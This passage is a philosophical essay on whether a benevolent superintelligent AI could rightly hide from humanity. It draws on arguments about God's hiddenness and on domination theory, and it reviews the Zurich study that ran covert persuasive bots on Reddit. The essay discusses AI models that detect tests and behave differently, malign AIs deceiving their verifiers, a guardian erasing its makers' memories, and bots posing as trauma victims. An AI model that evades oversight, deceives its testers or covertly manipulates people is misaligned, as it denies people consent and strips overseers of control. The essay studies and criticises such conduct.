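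An open AI could also be patient and malign, and if it were a perfect deceiver, openness would not expose it. But people could question it, compare its forecasts with what happened and ask independent experts to examine its reasons, which they can't do if the AI is hidden. Suppose each check has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a malign AI and never wrongly accuses a benign one. A malign AI would have only about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 200 checks, so if the AI passed them all, the odds that it was benign would be about seven and a half times higher than before.

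### Testing a model that recognizes the test

Developers can't yet verify the values of their current systems. They can observe how a model behaves in tests, and they partly understand what happens inside it, but neither lets them prove how it will behave elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models sometimes detected that they were being tested, and that this could make them behave better. So a good result may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

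This makes Danaher's first conclusion harder to accept than it was in 2015, because it is no longer absurd to suspect that an AI behaves differently when tested. But a model can recognize a test without having a secret plan. It may have been trained on a lot of text about how people test AI systems and learned what they usually want to see.

The problem reverses Kant's worry about an evident God. Here people are the observers, and they have to hide from the AI to find out how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. God would not need to hide for this purpose, since he is supposed to know already what people are like.

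Testers would find it difficult to hide what they were doing from a superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that even if programmers secretly monitored its thinking, it might guess this and change how it thought. Testers would most want to know what the AI would do if nobody could stop it. But they can test it safely only while they can still stop it, and the AI may know this.

### Checking the AI before it hides

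The best reply is that people could check the AI thoroughly before it goes into hiding. Airline passengers can reasonably board an aeroplane they have not inspected because other people have inspected it. Similarly, if an AI's makers had established that it was benign, they might reasonably let it go into hiding.

To know that a hidden AI is good, its makers would need a test that a malign AI would probably fail. Suppose they start at even odds, and a benign AI always passes the test while a malign one passes once in a thousand attempts. A single pass then raises the odds that the AI is benign to 1,000 to 1. But if a malign AI would also pass every time, even a hundred passes would leave the odds unchanged. Instead of relying on more tests of that kind, the makers would probably need to understand the AI's internal workings well enough to tell what it is aiming at, even if it is trying to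 mislead them. Nobody can do this with a superintelligence now, but learning how would largely answer the worry about a patient malign AI.

The makers would also have to make sure that the AI they had examined was the one that went into hiding, since someone could copy it and alter the copy. They would have to check its judgement as well as its intentions, because an AI might sincerely want to help people but be badly mistaken about what is good for them.

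Later changes to the AI are a harder problem. Airlines keep inspecting their aeroplanes, but nobody would inspect the AI again once it had hidden. It would have to keep learning about new weapons and diseases, and it might rewrite parts of itself or build a successor. If each year brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change that turned it against people's interests, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of staying benign for a century. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, this would fall to 37 per cent.

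A defender can reply that a benign AI would want to stay benign. It would know that a malign successor could harm the people it cares about, so it would take great care over every change. This is a good answer to the worry that the AI might deliberately change its goals, but a weaker one to the worry that it might make small mistakes without noticing. Small mistakes can add up, as when a carpenter measures each plank against the last one instead of the first and ends up far from the right length. The AI could guard against this by keeping a copy of its original self to compare with.

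But new knowledge could change what the AI did even if its values stayed the same. Suppose the makers verify that the AI wants people to be healthy. Fifty years later, it discovers that lonely people die much earlier than anyone had thought, and it starts secretly arranging friendships and marriages. A copy of its original self would do the same with the same information, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. The makers might have objected to these arrangements if they had thought of them. They could prevent such surprises by not letting the AI learn anything new, but then it would be useless against new dangers.

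Even if the makers verified that the AI was good, later generations could not know this while it stayed hidden. If the makers kept their records, the AI would not be hidden from anyone who read them. If the AI erased what the makers knew, as Tegmark's Prometheus does, nobody would remember that it had been verified. A defender might reply that the AI could still be good, and that this is what matters. Even so, the verification that gave the makers a reason to let the AI hide would give the people who later lived under it no reason to trust it.

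The makers could instead appoint a small group of inspectors who know about the AI, examine it every few years and can switch it off. This would deal better with later changes, and most people would still not know that the AI existed. But the AI would have years between inspections to influence who became an inspector and what they believed. The inspectors would need a way to tell whether the AI had been secretly steering them too.

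## What an AI would owe to the people it hides from

God, if he exists, made the people he hides from, but an AI guardian, even one whose makers had verified that it was good, would be hiding from those makers and their descendants. This changes what authority it could claim over them and what it would have to do to stay hidden.

### Who made whom

Theists have often held that people owe God something because he made them. In a 2025 article, the philosopher Joshua Brecka mentions worship, obedience and a debt of gratitude. Some philosophers also treat God's right to command people as a kind of property right, an idea that may go back to Locke. A creator might have duties too. Perhaps God owes people love or deliverance from evil, though some think even a perfect being need not promote its creatures' well-being.

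Brecka suggests testing these claims by imagining that people create a generally intelligent AI. If the AI would have no duty to worship its engineers, that is some evidence that people don't owe God worship just because God made them. If the engineers would have a duty to look after the AI's well-being, God presumably has the same duty to people, which makes the problem of evil harder to solve. Brecka allows that the cases differ, since people are not perfectly good.

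He doesn't discuss guardians, but the comparison also works for a creature that becomes more powerful than its creators. If people own whatever they make, then they own the AI, and it is keeping their property from them when it hides. If nobody can own a mind, then ownership gives neither side any authority, so the AI still gains nothing.

Gratitude would mostly go from the AI to its makers. People might also owe the AI thanks for protecting them, but that wouldn't give it authority over them, just as pulling a stranger out of a river doesn't give a man the right to choose her career.

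A defender might do better to compare the guardian with a parent, who makes decisions for young children and keeps some things from them because they can't yet judge for themselves. But the AI would be more like a daughter who has become far more capable than her ageing father. She may be right to hide his car keys and quietly pay his bills if he has dementia, but she has no right to run his life in secret while his mind is sound, even if she would run it better.

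The defender could answer that everybody is like the father with dementia next to a superintelligence. But the daughter may take over because her father no longer understands his own affairs. Understanding them better than he does would not be enough. Most adults understand their own affairs well enough. They may not understand engineered viruses, which is a good reason to let an expert deal with those, but a surgeon's patient also needs an expert and can still refuse the operation.

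So the guardian could claim authority only from what it knows and can do, not from having created people. Its makers might also owe it something. If the answer to Brecka's question about well-being is yes, people would have duties to an AI they had built to hide, and most of them could never fulfill those duties because they wouldn't know it existed.

### The people who remember building it

A God who wants to stay hidden only has to avoid revealing himself. Nobody watched him come into existence, so he doesn't need people to forget anything.

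Some people know about an AI from the start. Engineers have written its code, managers have approved its budget, and suppliers have sold it electricity. If the AI is to hide completely, these people have to lie about it for the rest of their lives, agree to have their memories erased, or have them erased without being asked, as happens in Tegmark's story of Prometheus. Erasing the makers' memories without their consent seems the worst of these, because if the AI owes gratitude to anyone, it owes it to them, and it would be treating them as a threat to its secrecy.

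Voluntary forgetting would be kinder to the makers, but it would leave behind emails, invoices and relatives with questions. For each of these, the AI would have to destroy a record or invent a story. People generally think lying is worse than keeping quiet, and a theist can say that God only keeps quiet. That defense isn't available to a hidden guardian, because its silence would depend on lies that it or its makers had told.

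(The lie could be quite small. The makers might announce that the project had failed and go home. But they would have to repeat this to every journalist, auditor and grandchild who asked, and no one could ever correct it.)

### Why a kind master is still a master

Lying wrongs the people who are lied to, but a guardian that never needed to lie might still wrong people by having so much power over them. Political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the recent revival of republican political thought treats domination as the primary political evil. ("Republican" here refers to an old tradition about freedom, not to a party.)

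The leading figure in this revival is the philosopher Philip Pettit. By his definition, someone dominates another person to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in some of the choices she is in a position to make. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Roman writers. They thought a free person could make a standard range of choices, protected by law, whatever anybody else wished. A slave lacked this freedom even if his master was kind and never gave an order, since he did as he liked only because his master let him.

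Pettit also describes three signs of domination, which we can treat as tests:

- **Contestability.** Dominated people have no effective way to challenge the person with power over them.
- **Common knowledge.** Anyone who pays attention to the relationship, including the people in it, can tell who has power over whom.
- **The eyeball test.** People who are free of domination can look others in the eye, while dominated people have reason to flatter and grovel.

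In 2025 the philosopher Toni Alimi used this account to argue that God would dominate people even if he were perfectly good. He starts from the Book of Job, where Job complains that he can't get a fair hearing because his accuser is also his judge. God can interfere with anybody's choices, and nobody can resist him, appeal to a higher authority or move out of his reach. Alimi concludes that people's relationship with God is unjust, because it is one of domination and domination is unjust. He notes that believers often call themselves God's slaves, which suggests that the relationship passes the test of common knowledge too.

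A theist will probably reply that God's goodness makes his power harmless. Alimi answers that only outside checks reduce domination, and that a kind master's slave has no such check. He adds that even a good God might act against a particular person's interests. A loving father might take food from one of his children to feed another. In many theodicies, God lets one person suffer for a greater good, so a theist who accepts such a theodicy can't promise each person that God will never sacrifice her interests.

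Another reply is that people need God's rule as children need their parents. In response, Alimi imagines a man in the slave-owning American South who finds an abandoned black child in the woods. He keeps her as a slave and treats her gently, because he knows anyone else who caught her would be crueller. She is better off with him, but the relationship is still unjust. Alimi thinks the power of ordinary parents is acceptable only where laws and institutions protect the child from it.

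Many theists will think the argument has gone wrong if it makes God comparable to a slave owner. They can say that domination is bad because the powerful might misuse their power, and that a perfect being can't misuse it. This is a reasonable objection to Alimi, though his point about greater goods makes it harder to defend.

That reply is much worse for an AI, because nobody can take its goodness for granted. An AI also has a remedy that God may lack. Alimi ends by suggesting that God could perhaps solve the problem by giving people the power to block his interference, then lists the difficulties this would raise for an almighty sovereign. Engineers could give people that power over an AI by building one that people can stop, so if an AI dominates people, somebody could have prevented it.

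### Domination that nobody notices

Job knew of God and could accuse him, but people under a hidden AI guardian can't complain to it, vote against it, take it to court or leave its territory, because they don't know it exists. The guardian therefore fails the test of contestability more completely than any human master, whose slaves can run away or revolt.

If we went by the other two tests alone, we would reach the odd conclusion that the guardian dominates no one. Nobody knows that the guardian has power over them, so that power isn't common knowledge. Nobody flatters it either, and people look each other in the eye as they always did.

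But the tests only describe what domination usually looks like, and Pettit's definition doesn't depend on whether the weaker person knows. Suppose a woman believes that she owns her house, while her uncle secretly holds the deeds and could evict her tomorrow. He is fond of her and leaves her alone. She doesn't feel she has to be nice to him, and she is happier than she would be if she knew. But she can live there only as long as he lets her. A tenant would ask him for a lease and save money in case he changed his mind, but she does neither.

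People who knew that a machine could overrule any choice they made might feel humiliated every day or spend their lives trying to please it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would make us something like its pets. Hiding the guardian would spare people the humiliation and the urge to please it, but it would keep its power over them, and they would lose whatever chance they had to limit it.

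A defender of the guardian can accept that it dominates people but argue that extinction would be worse. This may be true, and Alimi himself allows that domination can leave people better off. But the argument supports having some kind of guardian, not keeping it hidden. People who have to live under such a power have even more reason to want a say in what it does.

### A vote to be protected in secret

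The best reply is that people could authorize the guardian in advance. Cities use unmarked police cars that drivers can't identify, but residents can know about the policy and vote for a council that would end it. People could similarly vote on whether to have a secret guardian and agree not to know what it does.

Such a vote would matter a lot, because it would show that the guardian hadn't simply seized power. It would also answer someone who voted in favour and later complained that nobody had asked her. It would not fully answer someone who voted against. People who lose an ordinary vote can campaign to reverse it, but if everyone has to forget the vote, nobody can do that, including supporters who would have changed their minds.

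The voters could also set limits, for instance that the guardian may stop nuclear wars and pandemics but may not interfere in elections. How much this helps depends on what keeps the guardian within them. If the AI obeys the limits only because it wants to, people are relying on its goodwill, as the kind master's slave relies on his master's. If it has no access to voting machines or the news, its limits don't depend on its goodwill. But a superintelligence could probably get around most physical barriers, and people who had never heard of it would not notice if it did.

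Critics of Pettit object that by his standard nobody is ever free, because a large enough group of citizens could always unite against the rest. If they are right, a guardian would have to leave people no more dominated than they are under a decent government, which courts can overrule and voters can dismiss. It wouldn't have to remove all domination, since no government does.

That suggests making the guardian open to recall. Every ten years, people could vote on whether any secret guardian that exists should shut down. They could vote without knowing what it had done, or even whether anyone had built one, but they would need some basis for deciding. The guardian might publish a list of its interventions after thirty years, much as governments release old files. This would keep most of the secrecy that helps it work, since nobody could use the list to plan around its current methods. But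 after the first thirty years, everyone would know the guardian existed. The vote would also reduce domination only if the guardian could not ignore the result.

### People born after the vote

Eighty years after the vote, someone who was 18 at the time will be 98, and almost everyone the guardian protects will have had no part in authorizing it.

Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them. Americans live under one written by men who died two centuries ago. But they can read it, argue about what it means and amend it, and by keeping it they arguably consent to it. The descendants of the guardian's voters could do none of this if nobody told them the guardian existed. The voters could agree not to be told themselves, but it is hard to see how they could agree to this forever on their descendants' behalf.

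Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim on the assumption that she would consent, because they can't wake her in time to ask. A defender of the guardian might say that later generations would consent too. But the guardian could ask them whenever it liked, and they can't answer only because it has chosen not to tell them it exists.

Telling each generation would solve most of the problem. If every citizen learned at 18 that a guardian might exist, what it was allowed to do and how to vote it out, each generation would renew the consent. The guardian would still hide its methods and interventions, perhaps for very good reasons, but citizens would know about the arrangement they lived under.

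### Secret bots on r/changemyview

People have already found out, on a tiny scale, that an AI was secretly influencing them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

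*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft that was never peer reviewed, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first used only the text of the post. For the second, another AI guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the system wrote 16 drafts, ranked them in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner about 15 minutes later so that it would not look automatic.

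The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers set aside those that had since been deleted. The share of replies that won a delta was:

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with guesses about the author | 18% |
| AI, with the post only | 17% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% |
| Human replies | 3% |

The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks. The researchers randomized only between the kinds of AI reply, and they skipped posts that needed knowledge of recent events, while ordinary users did not. More than half of the posts had also dropped out. The profiles seem to have made little difference, since the gap between 18 and 17 per cent could easily be due to chance. Still, there is now little doubt that AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments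 in which people talked either to an AI or to a human persuader.

The bots also lied about who they were. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some personal identity or experience. The forum's moderators announced in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

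The researchers noted that no user had ever said they suspected an AI wrote the comments. Reddit's own systems may have been better at detecting the accounts. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that 21 of the 34 accounts became invisible to other users within two weeks.

### What the ethics committee said, and what the users said

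The draft states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university gave the Post a slightly different account, saying the committee had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and told them that participants should know as much as possible and that they should follow the forum's rules. The committee's advice was not binding. The moderators added that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments they first proposed to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

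The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment was over. They apologized for breaking the rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the question was important, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that people who knew about the experiment would not have behaved naturally. A defender of a concealed guardian would similarly argue that its purpose is good, that it does little harm, and that it would not work if people knew about it.

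Many users were furious. "The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen" (The Atlantic, 2025) quotes them calling it "violating" and "shameful", and one researcher said the team had received dozens of death threats. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told the Post he felt violated, although he thought the researchers meant well. The moderators said they would have refused if asked beforehand.

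MacGregor was angry about what had happened in the months before he knew. The researchers would certainly have caused less anger by saying nothing, and one could argue that they would have done less harm, because disclosure caused all this distress. But if silence made what happened acceptable, any deception would be acceptable as long as nobody found out. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that taking part in a study is a service, so people have a right to hear about its risks, even low ones.

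The damage also spread to people no bot had answered. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who wondered whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Someone who discovered a hidden guardian after thirty years would have much more to question, such as whether it had arranged her marriage.

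The moderators could contest what the researchers had done only after the experiment ended, when they learned of it. They filed a complaint, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the committee promised stricter reviews, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

A guardian that prevents wars has a far better excuse for hiding than a team that wants to measure persuasion. Still, the Zurich team's claim that it had no alternative was hasty. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, participants gave informed consent before a partner tried to persuade them, and they weren't told whether that partner was a human or an AI. The Zurich team could fairly answer that volunteers in a study behave differently from people on a forum, but this means only that asking first would have made its study somewhat less realistic.

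### What the law and the developers require

European law now requires some of the openness that the forum's users wanted. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Article 50 covers AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognize emotions or sort people by their biometric data. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these duties don't depend on a system's risk level under the law.

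The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed much of the Act in 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts. But Article 50 mostly kept its date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes one exception, a transition period until 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 as €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

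The Act also bans some manipulation outright. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the ban covers purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions.

Lawmakers wrote these rules for chatbots and advertisers, and the rules fit some kinds of guardian better than others. An AI that argued with people on forums under false names would be the kind of case Article 50 addresses, but one that quietly deflected asteroids would not interact with anyone. Tegmark's protector god, which plants ideas in people's minds, looks more like a case for the ban on manipulation, though its defender would say that it improves people's decisions.

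The companies that might build a superintelligence have published similar principles. Jaidka and Ahmed report that OpenAI's usage policies restrict fake online engagement and require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits them from steering users towards an agenda of their own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats any influence on people that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

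The companies can rewrite these promises, and a model may not live up to them. But a concealed guardian that steered people would have to break them every day. A company that wanted to build one would first have to drop those promises, and unless it did so in secret, people could ask why.
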